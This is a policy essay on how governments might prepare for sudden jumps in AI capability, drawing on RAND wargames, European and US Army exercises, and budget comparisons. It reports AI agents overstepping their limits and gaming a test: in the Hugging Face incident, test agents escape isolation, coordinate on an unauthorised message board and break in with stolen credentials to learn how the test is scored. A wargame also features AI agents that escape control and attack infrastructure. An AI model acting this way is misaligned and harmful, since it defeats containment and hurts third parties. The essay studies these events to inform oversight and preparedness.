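*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six sessions of an exercise about a race for AGI. Players first learn that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has passed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks for direct government support.

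Players' recommendations depended heavily on whether they believed AGI would give its first owner a first-mover advantage. Those who believed this favoured a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. They also more seriously considered options that might help American AI but could destabilise relations with China. Players who worried more about AI's dangers to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

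The players also wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether the advantage would last. CAISI, as a testing agency, could check whether the company's model performed as claimed, which would matter because a company seeking public money has a reason to exaggerate. But testing the model could not show whether the lead would last, because that would depend on how quickly China could copy the model and how well each country used it.

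Many players, when they had to choose under pressure, wanted to help American companies go faster. They suggested investing capital, relaxing energy regulations and giving laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. These steps would neither make AI safer to develop nor defend anyone against a Chinese system, except by helping the United States build its own first.

*Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article, describes the six sessions of another RAND scenario, Cyber Surprise. In the scenario, American intelligence discovers that China has built LING MAO, an AI system that automates software engineering. Soon afterwards, China starts repairing its networks so quickly that American spies lose access they have had for years. Over the next week, cyberattacks hit American factories, banks and telephone networks, and disrupt Taiwan just before a typhoon. The evidence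 points to Beijing but does not prove that it ordered the attacks.

Many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use their remaining access before they lost it. Others suggested stealing the model. Some called the situation "use-it-or-lose-it", which is how a declining state reasons before a preventive attack. The players were willing to take these risks without reliable intelligence about what LING MAO could do or how far comparable American models had progressed.

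The scenario suggests that repairing one's own networks can alarm a rival that relies on access to them, because the rival may see the repairs as a loss of power. Attacks on the American economy followed the repairs, so the repairs alone might not have made players so aggressive. But a government planning a very fast defensive campaign should expect foreign intelligence agencies to notice, and to wonder what else its AI can do.

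RAND has since developed a game called Breakwater to study when competitors in the AI race would attack each other's projects. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) examines influences including beliefs about the speed of AI development.

### Attacks of unknown origin

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) summarises four sessions held over two months from spring 2025. In the scenario, a huge cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power companies, and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. The players do not know at first who is attacking. A week later, they learn that AI agents acting on their own were responsible. The agents have spread around the world and taken control of factories, and they have not communicated with anyone.

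The players wanted to respond differently to each possible culprit, and the responses were incompatible. If China was behind the attack, the players considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the players wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI had escaped human control, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks. A wrong guess could therefore have led them to mobilise against the country whose cooperation they needed most.

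One of their main requests was therefore the ability to trace the attack. They also identified three actions, mostly resilience measures, that would be sensible whoever was responsible: strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolating data centres that might be infected, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

Players wanted to shut down vulnerable systems without shutting down everything, but did not know which systems were at risk or whether the government could coordinate a shutdown with the owners. Some suggested building physical switches into machines, because an infected machine might not respond to a software command. Others raised security and civil rights concerns, because whoever controlled the switches could misuse them.

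The players had less idea how to attack the AI itself. Their suggestions ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area and so might do as much harm to hospitals and power companies as the AI had. Many players thought that once the agents had spread this far, an effective response might be almost impossible. The players also disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy suspect machines, because some of those machines might be needed for recovery.

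*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen et al., 2026) reports a larger set of exercises about biology, with 119 participants in ten sessions. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, causing a pandemic while several governments and other groups race to get similar weapons. The players' top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. They debated whether restricting AI models would be more useful than focusing on the people likely to misuse them. Surveillance partly avoids that dispute because it can detect an outbreak whichever AI model, if any, helped create the virus.

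RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes seven games in which China exploits public anger about AI and job losses, then physically attacks AI infrastructure. Attribution was again slow, as players struggled to distinguish genuine protest from foreign influence in time to respond. State and local officials might face such a campaign first, without clear communication with federal agencies or enough knowledge of the AI systems involved.

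### Cabinets in Europe, cyber units in America

European officials had somewhat different problems in three exercises that RAND Europe developed with UK AISI and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes the sessions, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers whose government had supported and funded the maker of a frontier model called FlowGPT. Criminals were using the model for large-scale cyberattacks.

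To act against the company, ministers had to admit that they had supervised it badly and accept the political and economic consequences of harming a national champion. They also had no reliable way to test the model themselves, so they depended on the company's account of the risks. In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, so the government could no longer solve the problem through its influence over FlowGPT's maker.

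The officials spent time arguing about whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, and wanted thresholds agreed in advance. They couldn't decide what to protect first because nobody had reviewed which infrastructure was most exposed, and they wanted those reviews done beforehand too. They also found international negotiation too slow to begin during the crisis. Part of the testing problem may now be easier to solve, because the European Commission gained the power to demand access to general-purpose models a month after Shamir and colleagues published their findings.

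The US Army's exercise of May 2026 focused on defending military networks. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* describes a scenario in which a Pacific crisis in 2027 has become a cyber war, and an enemy's AI adapts its attacks to the army's defences faster than people can respond. Executives from 14 technology companies suggested what to do, and officers and officials questioned them.

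Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, concluded that telling people to patch faster was unrealistic. The army already uses AI to detect intrusions and now wants AI agents that can also stop them. To use such agents, the army would have to decide how much human supervision to give up, and Eubank's staff began work on a scale that would allow agents more freedom in war than in peace. Eubank also wrote down 19 lessons, none of which was to buy a product.

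The exercise still led to a plan to buy several existing tools quickly, with money the army had already set aside, and test them in two cyber defence units. This is a sensible way to shorten lead time, but the ideas call for some caution because they came from executives who know the technology well but whose companies might profit from the army's decision to use more of it.

### What players asked for

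The table sorts the main requests by the kind of preparation they involve.

| Request | Kind of preparation | Exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Government ability to assess advanced AI quickly, without relying on companies' claims | Shaping | Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency, European exercises |
| Agreed ways for officials and AI companies to share information and work together | Shaping | Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency, European exercises |
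| International channels or agreements ready before a crisis | Shaping | Robot Insurgency, European exercises |
| AI agents that can stop intrusions themselves | Counter-capability | US Army exercise |
| Means to attack or sabotage a dangerous AI system | Counter-capability | Cyber Surprise, Robot Insurgency |
| Ways to deter other states from taking advantage of the crisis | Counter-capability | Robot Insurgency |
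| Biological surveillance and early warning | Resilience | Viral Uplift |
| Backup systems and secure communications | Resilience | Robot Insurgency |
| Advance reviews of which infrastructure is most exposed | Resilience | European exercises |
| Plans for protecting infrastructure and limiting economic damage | Resilience | Cyber Surprise, Robot Insurgency |

The ability to trace an attack is missing from the usual categories because it serves all three purposes. A military commander needs it to retaliate, a diplomat needs it to know whether to ask Beijing for help, and a network operator may need it to find every machine the attacker has entered. It may therefore be a better investment than its absence suggests.

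These games show what the participants wanted but don't test whether it would have worked. Players in RAND's games didn't have to pay for the capabilities they requested, so they could ask for secure communications, better intelligence and spare infrastructure without choosing among them. The scenario also influenced the answers. People facing an invented pandemic unsurprisingly asked for disease surveillance, and people facing an AI that had already spread everywhere wanted a way to attack it. Smith and colleagues say they deliberately emphasised loss of control in their scenario.

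Only 17 of the 50 participants in Robot Insurgency were current or former members of the US government. The others were analysts, and in one session nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. RAND also invited people partly because they worked on AI policy or had shown an interest in it, so a different group, such as power company managers, might have produced a different list.

Several findings recur. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, which covers 26 further games, also recommends that governments evaluate frontier models themselves instead of relying on companies' reports. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) recommends more AI expertise and access for government, and stronger infrastructure. But RAND produced all of this work, and most of its games use the same method, so the agreement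 is weaker evidence than it would be among independent groups.

Better experiments are possible. Smith and colleagues propose running the same scenario again with players who can trace the attack quickly or whose infrastructure is already better protected, to see whether these advantages change their decisions. Another approach is Tantalus, a tightly structured game that its designers describe in War on the Rocks. Many people play it, and researchers analyse the resulting data to study how well deterrence works in cyberspace. Such games can test how people respond to a threat, but not whether a defence would stop an attack, because the designers decide that. Real incidents can provide evidence of this, though they are messier.

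### Mythos Preview and the order of repairs

Claude Mythos Preview gave governments a chance to act on a jump in hacking ability before criminals had the same tool. ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power* describes a 27-year-old flaw the model found in open-source software used worldwide that experts had thought secure. When Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon cyber official, told one of the software's original developers about the flaw, the developer was too surprised to speak.

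UK AISI had access to the model in April 2026, and its tests showed capabilities well above the earlier trend. Evaluation access worked much as its advocates intend. The result gave British officials a reason to hurry but did not repair any software.

Repairs depended much more on Anthropic. ChinaTalk describes the company's Project Glasswing as an attempt to build a private version of the "vulnerabilities equities process", the American government's procedure for deciding whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it secret for spying. A company was therefore making choices that affected national security, such as who should learn of a flaw first and how long to keep it quiet.

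In April the American government was not ready to organise the repairs itself. Neither the June executive order nor the Treasury's clearinghouse existed yet, so the government had no established way to turn a discovery in a company's laboratory into repairs at thousands of utilities and hospitals. The European players had asked for something similar, to know in advance which systems were most exposed.

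The ability to retaliate militarily would not have helped with this problem, because nobody had attacked. Military experts could still help by using such a model to find flaws in their own networks. They might also be tempted to keep some flaws secret, since repairing a browser for American users also repairs it for Chinese users and closes a possible way into Chinese networks. Cyber Surprise shows how strongly officials may feel about losing such access. An agency that both breaks into foreign networks and advises on repairs at home will often have to choose between disclosing a flaw and keeping it secret, and civilian officials should have a say in that choice.

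### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, resembled the first turn of Robot Insurgency on a much smaller scale. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, the models found a way onto the internet, then used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to break into Hugging Face so they could complete the test.

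OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. The delay in RAND's scenario was therefore realistic, since the government there also takes about a week to learn that autonomous AI agents caused an attack.

METR's independent investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored. An analyst who knew only that hundreds of coordinated attackers had used unknown flaws against an important AI company might reasonably have suspected a foreign intelligence service.

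Private organizations provided the existing capacity that helped most. Hugging Face told others about the break-in, OpenAI could connect it to its own test, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published separate accounts in August. Better containment would have prevented the attack. A government expert inside OpenAI might have noticed the message board earlier, although one visitor might not have seen much among so many agents.

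Officials also could not rely on hearing from the company, given the gaps in state reporting laws. A useful rule would require any company running agents with hacking skills to check its records promptly when someone reports an unexplained attack. This could be the quickest way to rule out an accident, because only the company has a full record of what its agents did. It would cost much less than a national system for tracing every cyberattack, though a company might miss or hide the evidence.

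Automated defences of the kind the army wants might have limited the damage if Hugging Face had been using them. A military unit that struck back at the source would have been attacking a test run by an American company. If officials had blamed China and retaliated, an embarrassing accident could have become an international crisis. The incident is therefore good evidence for containment, quick reporting and defensive automation, and for delaying retaliation until someone knows who is responsible.

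### The Medicare breach

OpenAI's systems also caused a breach at Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. The company did not report it to the Australian government until 10 September, at least ten weeks later. Until then, Australian officials had no report from OpenAI to prompt them to look for damage, close the way in or warn other agencies.

The remedy depends on when OpenAI learned of the breach. If it knew in June, a legal deadline with a serious penalty could have brought the report forward by many weeks. If it discovered the breach only shortly before reporting it, a deadline would have helped much less, and the missing capacity was either OpenAI's monitoring of its own systems or Medicare's monitoring of its networks.

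Under a national reporting law, the warning might also go to the wrong country. Even if the proposed FRONTIER Act covered a breach in Australia, the report would go to the US Department of Commerce, and US officials would still have to tell the Australian government. Australia could require companies that do business there to report to it directly. Shamir and colleagues suggest using public funding and procurement to get more information from developers, and a government that buys a company's AI could write a reporting duty into the contract.

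Counter-capabilities would have helped little here. A cyber command cannot respond to a breach it does not know about, and by September there was no attack to defeat. Ordinary security measures would have helped more, such as limiting what each account could do and keeping records good enough to reconstruct an intrusion months later. These measures do not depend on an AI company's honesty or on knowing that AI was involved.

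### If a state had been attacking

The Hugging Face and Medicare incidents were accidents caused by a company's own systems. The operator could stop its agents, examine its records and tell the victim what had happened. A hostile state would keep the attack going, conceal its part in it and probably choose a moment when the victim had other urgent problems. A military counter would not have helped in June or July, but that is very weak evidence about whether it would help against such an attack.

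On 21 July, the day after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran an exercise about such an attack for members of two House committees. In the scenario, set in summer 2027, China has effectively quarantined Taiwan and is preparing cyberattacks on the transport networks that American forces would need. A bipartisan group of legislators played the US government, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played the Chinese government.

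Unlike RAND's players, the legislators had limited resources. Each side divided its tokens among ten targets, five of them traditional, such as ports and railways, and five involving newer weaknesses, such as AI software that plans deliveries. A side won a target by placing at least three more tokens there than its opponent. Defense One (2026) reports that the legislators also had to decide whether moving American forces would deter China or make the crisis worse.

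The Americans spread their defences widely, and the agent concentrated on West Coast ports, causing delays of three to five days. When the Americans protected the main transport hubs, it kept attacking the ports and also attacked logistics software and the IT companies that connect shippers with the military. In the third move, it attacked undefended AI systems that forecast demand and schedule cargo. Corrupting their data could lead American planners to make bad decisions while the equipment still seemed to work.

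The rules almost guaranteed the attacker some success. Suppose each side has 20 tokens. If the defender puts two on each of the ten targets, an attacker who moves second can win four of them by placing five tokens on each. If the defender instead puts five on each of four targets, the attacker can win the other six with three tokens each. It is therefore more useful to know that the agent broke through in commercial services that the military relies on but does not own than to know that it broke through at all.

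CSIS recommends that the government map those services and require their suppliers to keep secure backups, practise reverting to earlier versions of AI models, and maintain manual procedures. It also wants intelligence agencies to keep detailed lists of signs that adversaries are adopting new AI. Although the exercise was about an attack by China, most of this advice concerns resilience and warning.

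That does not show that retaliation would be useless. The American team used its tokens for defence, so the game could not test whether a credible threat against Chinese networks would have stopped the attack on the ports. The agent's behaviour was also based largely on past Chinese operations, most of which people carried out with little help from AI. A state that had just gained a large advantage in AI might choose targets that do not appear in those records.

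## Whether the two kinds of spending compete, and how to divide a budget

Real governments, unlike the players in RAND's exercises, have to pay for what they ask for, but some purchases serve as both shaping measures and counter-capabilities. Testing AI models also costs very little compared with defence budgets, so money is less of an obstacle than it seems. The two kinds of preparation compete most for experts with security clearances, secure computers, senior officials' attention and AI companies' trust, none of which a government can buy quickly.

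### What both kinds need

A single test can help with shaping, defence and attack. Suppose CAISI finds that an unreleased model can break into a controller that many power stations use. Commerce officials can ask the company to delay the release, and the power stations can start repairs. The armed forces learn what to expect from a rival with a similar model, and what they could do to a rival that uses the same controller.

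In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) base a defence programme on this overlap. They argue that the people who study a threat usually best understand how to counter it. Vaccine designers, for instance, often have to work with the dangerous pathogen itself, in expensive laboratories with elaborate safeguards. Zelikow and colleagues expect AI to be similar, because the countermeasures will probably use advanced AI too. Eric Schmidt, one of the co-authors, proposed MAIM with Hendrycks and Wang three months later.

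A classified computing site is also useful for both purposes. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with President Trump, proposes that the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and others share secure data centres with the computing power of at least 100,000 H100 chips. It suggests they could be built in as little as 18 months.

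Shaping measures and counter-capabilities share much of the early analytical work, but little of the expensive equipment that follows. Testers can warn a navy that AI-guided drones will soon attack in swarms, but the navy still has to buy interceptors and train crews. Sabotaging a rival's project takes spies and hidden access that a testing programme would not need. Verification hardware, in turn, does little to defeat an attack.

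### What they compete for

Experts are the scarcest resource. According to the America First Policy Institute, CAISI has only 20 to 30 full-time employees. The White House's 2025 AI plan gave it a part in 15 tasks, including testing frontier models, helping to collect intelligence on foreign AI projects, and helping to write standards for secure data centres. Intelligence agencies also increasingly ask CAISI for help, so the two kinds of preparation already compete for its staff's time.

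A bigger budget would help only gradually. Ordinary federal salaries topped out at $195,200 in 2025 and the highest executive pay scale at $250,600, while the median software engineer at a leading AI company earned more than $500,000. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that CAISI needed more resources to attract talented people for temporary "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A new scheme to bring 1,000 technologists at a time into federal agencies drew 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. The scheme should ease the general shortage, but few applicants will have tested frontier models, and fewer still will have a security clearance.

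Secure computing is scarce too. In 2025 Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, acquired 28 H100 chips for classified work. Its chief data officer said he knew of nothing comparable on the Pentagon's classified networks. At the time, AI companies were building data centres with tens or hundreds of thousands of such chips. If a dangerous model appeared now, testers and cyber commanders might need the same few machines at the same time. A larger shared site would help, but someone would still have to decide in advance who gets priority in an emergency.

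Senior officials' time is hard to divide because the same people often oversee both kinds of preparation, as they do on the committee that the 2026 defence act created. An official who spends the week on a drone programme may not have time to work on an agreement with an AI company.

Counter-capabilities can also weaken the trust that shaping depends on. If a company's engineers learn that tests of their model helped plan a cyberattack, they may press the company to share less next time. Defensive work does much less harm to that trust, and companies may welcome help protecting their models from theft. A government can reduce this conflict by keeping test data from offensive planners, though it would lose some of the benefit of sharing the test.

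### Who should run the tests

Some of these conflicts depend on which agency does the testing. Supporters of a civilian agency argue that AI companies and foreign governments would cooperate less with a military or intelligence agency. CAISI has agreements with leading companies and several foreign governments, including Britain's. An ally may be happy to compare test methods with an agency in the Department of Commerce but reluctant to show the NSA where its defences are weak. Many of the people who build the models might be reluctant too. The America First Policy Institute reports that most staff at AI developers are foreign nationals, who would also struggle to get American clearances if the work became classified.

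Supporters of military or intelligence control reply that civilian testers would miss the worst dangers because they lack the necessary secrets. They are partly right, because, as Zelikow and colleagues point out, some tests and countermeasures may need classified information, police records or data from government networks. Zelikow and colleagues also worry that a hostile state might develop AI unlike anything private companies in democracies are building. Much of the evidence about such a system would have to come from spies.

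Testers do need access to secrets, but they could get it without working for the agencies that hold them. An October 2024 presidential memorandum made CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, a hub that could do classified work with the national security agencies. Britain had already linked its institute to its security services in a similar way. The Department of Energy is another useful partner, because its laboratories at Oak Ridge and Lawrence Livermore handle nuclear secrets without belonging to the Pentagon or an intelligence agency.

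The best arrangement is probably a civilian agency that deals with companies and allies and has a cleared team for secret work, while intelligence agencies would lead on foreign systems. The June 2026 order instead gives the NSA the final decision on which models are classed as dangerously capable at hacking. Companies have kept working with the government since then, but it is too early to tell whether they will be as open with the NSA as they have been with CAISI.

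### What governments spend

The budgets are hard to compare because most military totals include far more than preparation for advanced AI. The table gives American figures for fiscal 2026 and the committed total for UK AISI.

| Budget | Amount | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $10 million | The year's funding for testing, standards and research |
| UK AISI | More than $330 million | All the money committed to the institute, not one year's budget |
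| Pentagon, autonomy and AI | About $13.4 billion requested | Mostly drones and other uncrewed vehicles |
| Pentagon, cyber | About $15 billion requested | Network protection as well as cyber operations |
| Pentagon, information technology | $66.1 billion requested | All kinds of computing, from offices to command systems |
| Military Intelligence Program | $31 billion | Intelligence that supports tactical operations |
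| National Intelligence Program | $78.1 billion | Most other intelligence work, foreign and domestic |
| Civilian agencies, cybersecurity | About $12.5 billion | Cybersecurity across the civilian federal government |

The CAISI figure comes from FedScoop, the British figure from the America First Policy Institute, and the two intelligence figures from ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations*. The figures for Pentagon information technology and civilian cybersecurity come from FedScoop's *White House sets $75.7B topline IT budget for fiscal 2027*. The rows overlap, so adding them would count some spending more than once.

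Even so, raising CAISI's funding to $100 million would cost only an extra $90 million, or about 0.3 percent of the Military Intelligence Program's budget. The Institute for Progress asks for slightly less, $84 million a year. Representative Jay Obernolte sponsored a House bill to give CAISI a permanent basis in law and $20 million a year, but he thinks it will eventually need about $100 million. He offered an amendment for that amount in committee, then withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the agency would need.

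In practice CAISI doesn't compete with the armed forces for this money. Its funding comes through an annual bill for commerce, justice and science. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $81 billion for everything in that bill, including weather satellites, NASA and preparations for the 2030 census. Money saved by cancelling a drone would not automatically go to CAISI, since Congress would have to move it between bills. Shaping programmes therefore compete for a share of a civilian budget much smaller than the military one.

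The two kinds of spending do compete across the federal budget as a whole. For fiscal 2027, the White House asked Congress to raise defence funding by $500 billion, to $1.5 trillion, and to cut other discretionary spending by 10 percent, according to Akin's *White House Releases FY2027 Presidential Budget Request* (2026). CAISI's parent agency would lose $993 million, nearly a hundred times what CAISI received in 2026. CISA, which helps protect civilian networks and infrastructure, would lose $707 million, so the cuts would affect resilience as well as shaping.

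Congress may not agree. It largely rejected earlier proposals to cut CAISI's parent agency, and it had not passed defence funding for the year by 18 August, according to *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request* (Daniels, 2026). On 12 November, the bill that covers CAISI was still a draft from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026).

Money does matter for a shared computing site. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, 100,000 H100 chips would cost around $3 billion, not counting buildings, power or security. That is 300 times CAISI's annual funding, so only the largest departments could pay for it, perhaps with private partners. If the Pentagon paid, it might expect first use of the machines, so any promise of time for civilian testers should be in the original funding agreement.

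### Planning from scenarios

Officials still have to decide what to buy first. They usually rank threats by likelihood and damage and prepare for those at the top. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue that this works badly for AI because experts disagree so widely about what is likely. They cite Britain, where influenza topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but pandemic planners did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19.

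Capability-based planning starts from the response instead. Officials imagine a wide range of crises, ask what the government would have to be able to do in each, and buy what they would need most often or could least do without. Defence and disaster planners already use the method. Mengesha and colleagues adapt it to AI as follows:

1. They choose four types of crisis: loss of control, a dangerous concentration of power, biological attacks using AI, and cyberattacks using AI.
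2. For each type, they choose three yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone intended the harm or whether only a few actors have the technology. Three such questions give eight combinations, and they look for a severe scenario to fit each one. This stops planners from filling the list with their favourite threat, as American disaster planners did when they made 12 of 15 national scenarios about terrorism.
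3. They describe each capability as an action and a target, such as "contain" and "deployed models". Their list has 65.
4. For each scenario, they ask whether the capability would be useful, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then rate its effectiveness and its harm to others on three-point scales.
5. They apply a decision rule. The "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which a capability would be at least partly effective without doing severe harm. Other rules count only decisive measures, or only those without which the response to an existential disaster would fail.

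Suppose an unreleased model copies itself onto rented computers. To contain it, officials must find the computers and order their owners to shut them down. A government without the legal power to give that order could not get it in an afternoon. Containment might therefore be effective and indispensable, but only if governments prepare for it in advance.

In a pilot study by Mengesha and colleagues, two capabilities ranked highest under nearly every rule: mobilising the government's own institutions and acting jointly with other countries. Both mostly involve making arrangements in advance, such as deciding which agency leads in each type of crisis, and they cost little. But mobilising institutions was decisive in just 4 percent of scenarios. Containing deployed models, which is closer to a counter-capability, was decisive in 32 percent, the highest share. Coordination therefore helps in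 many crises, and containment is decisive in a smaller number.

Of the 13 capabilities rated, 12 generally needed advance preparation. The gap between what a crisis required and what a government could improvise was widest for loss of control, at 62 percent, and narrowest for cyberattacks, at 36 percent. Some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, so a government that had bought only half of them might still fail.

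These results are very preliminary. The team rated only a fifth of its 65 capabilities, did the rating itself, and used at most two raters for each. It also left out the costs of the capabilities and the actual strengths of any particular government. The method can suggest which capabilities to have ready, but not how much money to move between programmes.

It also says little so far about a rival unexpectedly taking the lead. None of the 13 capabilities was indispensable in "Winning the AGI Race", the scenario whose title comes closest. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that such a result means either that their list is missing something or that the problem isn't one for emergency response. Advocates of counter-capabilities could fairly say that the list is missing the means to offset a rival's new weapons. A government could test this by adding several scenarios about a foreign breakthrough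 and rating military counters alongside the 13 capabilities.

### Steps that suit several strategies

Planners can also look for measures that make sense whichever national strategy a government eventually chooses. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, set out six model strategies and finish with several "no-regret steps" as a foundation for a fuller plan. Pascal's Chatbot Q&amp;As' *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the AI Era*, a summary written by an AI model, lists the strategies by their main aims:

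- keep American companies ahead in AI, responsibly;
- spread AI through the American economy;
- make the United States the centre of the world's AI networks;
- make AI safe within the country;
- share the benefits among Americans;
- share the benefits with the rest of the world.

The preparations in dispute differ greatly in how well they serve these aims. Skilled government testers would help with nearly all of them, since customers at home and abroad are more likely to use AI they have reason to trust. Stronger power grids and hospital networks would also help, because an economy that uses more AI has more to lose from a failure. Sabotaging a rival's project might preserve the American lead, but foreign customers would then have good reason to avoid depending on American networks.

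The test favours shaping and resilience partly because none of the six aims is mainly about defeating an enemy's attack. A seventh strategy built around that aim would make military counters look much better. No-regret planning and scenario planning share the weakness that whoever writes the list influences the answer.

*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to fund both. It argues that to benefit from AI, humanity needs a way of living with it that leaves people meaningful control, and enough stability among competing states to build that way of life. Each depends on the other, because a war might deprive a country of the chance to use excellent domestic safeguards, and a country that deterred every attack might still lose control of its own AI. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai emphasises keeping humanity's options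 open. For a budget, that favours purchases with several possible uses over equipment for one predicted crisis.

### A break-even calculation

How much of the remaining money should go to each kind of preparation depends on where a jump is likely to happen. The following figures are invented to show how the choice works. Suppose the same budget could avert these amounts of loss:

| | Jump at home | Jump by a rival |
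|---|---|---|
| Shaping measures | 40 | 10 |
| Counter-capabilities | 10 | 50 |

Let *p* be the chance that a rival makes the jump. On average, shaping averts a loss of 40 − 30*p*, and counters avert 10 + 40*p*. Counters are better only when *p* is above 30/70, or 43 percent. If building them provokes rivals and adds a loss of 10, the threshold rises to 40/70, or 57 percent.

These calculations assume that a jump is certain. If the chance of a jump is 50 percent, the expected benefits halve but the harm from provocation stays the same, so the threshold rises to 71 percent. A government that is unsure whether AI will jump should therefore be more reluctant to buy provocative counters than one that is sure. For purely defensive work, the harm from provocation would be close to zero.

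Few governments would put their whole budget into one kind of spending. Suppose the first purchases are the most valuable, so that half the budget buys three-quarters of each benefit. Without provocation, an even split is better than spending everything on either kind whenever *p* is between about 7 and 85 percent. Most plausible estimates of *p* fall within that range, so officials would not have to agree on an exact number before starting.

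An even split loses this advantage if a preparation works only when it is complete. If half the budget bought only a quarter of each benefit, splitting it would be worse than spending it all on the better one, whatever the value of *p*. The pilot study suggests that preparation for loss of control may be like this. A sensible budget would therefore fully fund a few sets of capabilities, starting with the experts and computing that both kinds of preparation share, instead of giving every programme a little.

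### States without frontier laboratories

For most countries, a sudden jump in AI capability will happen abroad. The AI that harms Denmark or Australia could easily be an ally's, as in the Medicare breach. A small state has little influence over the laboratory responsible and little chance of sabotaging a great power's project, so its money is best spent on protecting its own people from harmful AI, whichever country it comes from.

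Governments should therefore spend most of the money on resilience. Researchers at RAND argue that resilience depends less on how companies develop models than on how people use them and on the infrastructure around them. Even a country with no AI industry can pay for software repairs, offline backups and manual controls.

It also needs a few experts of its own to interpret test results from CAISI and UK AISI, and to examine open-weight models, which they can do without a company's permission. The equipment need not be expensive. Central Command's 28 chips would have cost less than $900,000 at 2025 prices, and a similar cluster could run large open-weight models for a small team. Singapore has committed about $39 million in total to its AI safety institute and Canada about $36 million, according to the America First Policy Institute. Both amounts are more than the $30 million CAISI had received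 since it began. A very small state could share a team with its neighbours.

Alliances can provide some of the rest. Zelikow and colleagues want the United States to build AI defences with a coalition because the talent, chips, cloud services and software come from many countries. A state that makes chip equipment or hosts data centres might therefore ask for early warnings or test results in return for its cooperation. Mengesha and colleagues add that allies can easily share crisis scenarios because these describe possible threats and contain no secret intelligence. They also note that a government can cut off computing power more easily if the computers are on its own territory.

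Other useful steps cost almost nothing, such as naming lead agencies in advance, practising with allies and writing incident reporting into AI contracts. A military cyber unit is worth having if it protects important networks and can update its tools quickly. Hidden access to a great power's systems is a poor investment for a small country because it is expensive to maintain and could provoke retaliation the country could not withstand.
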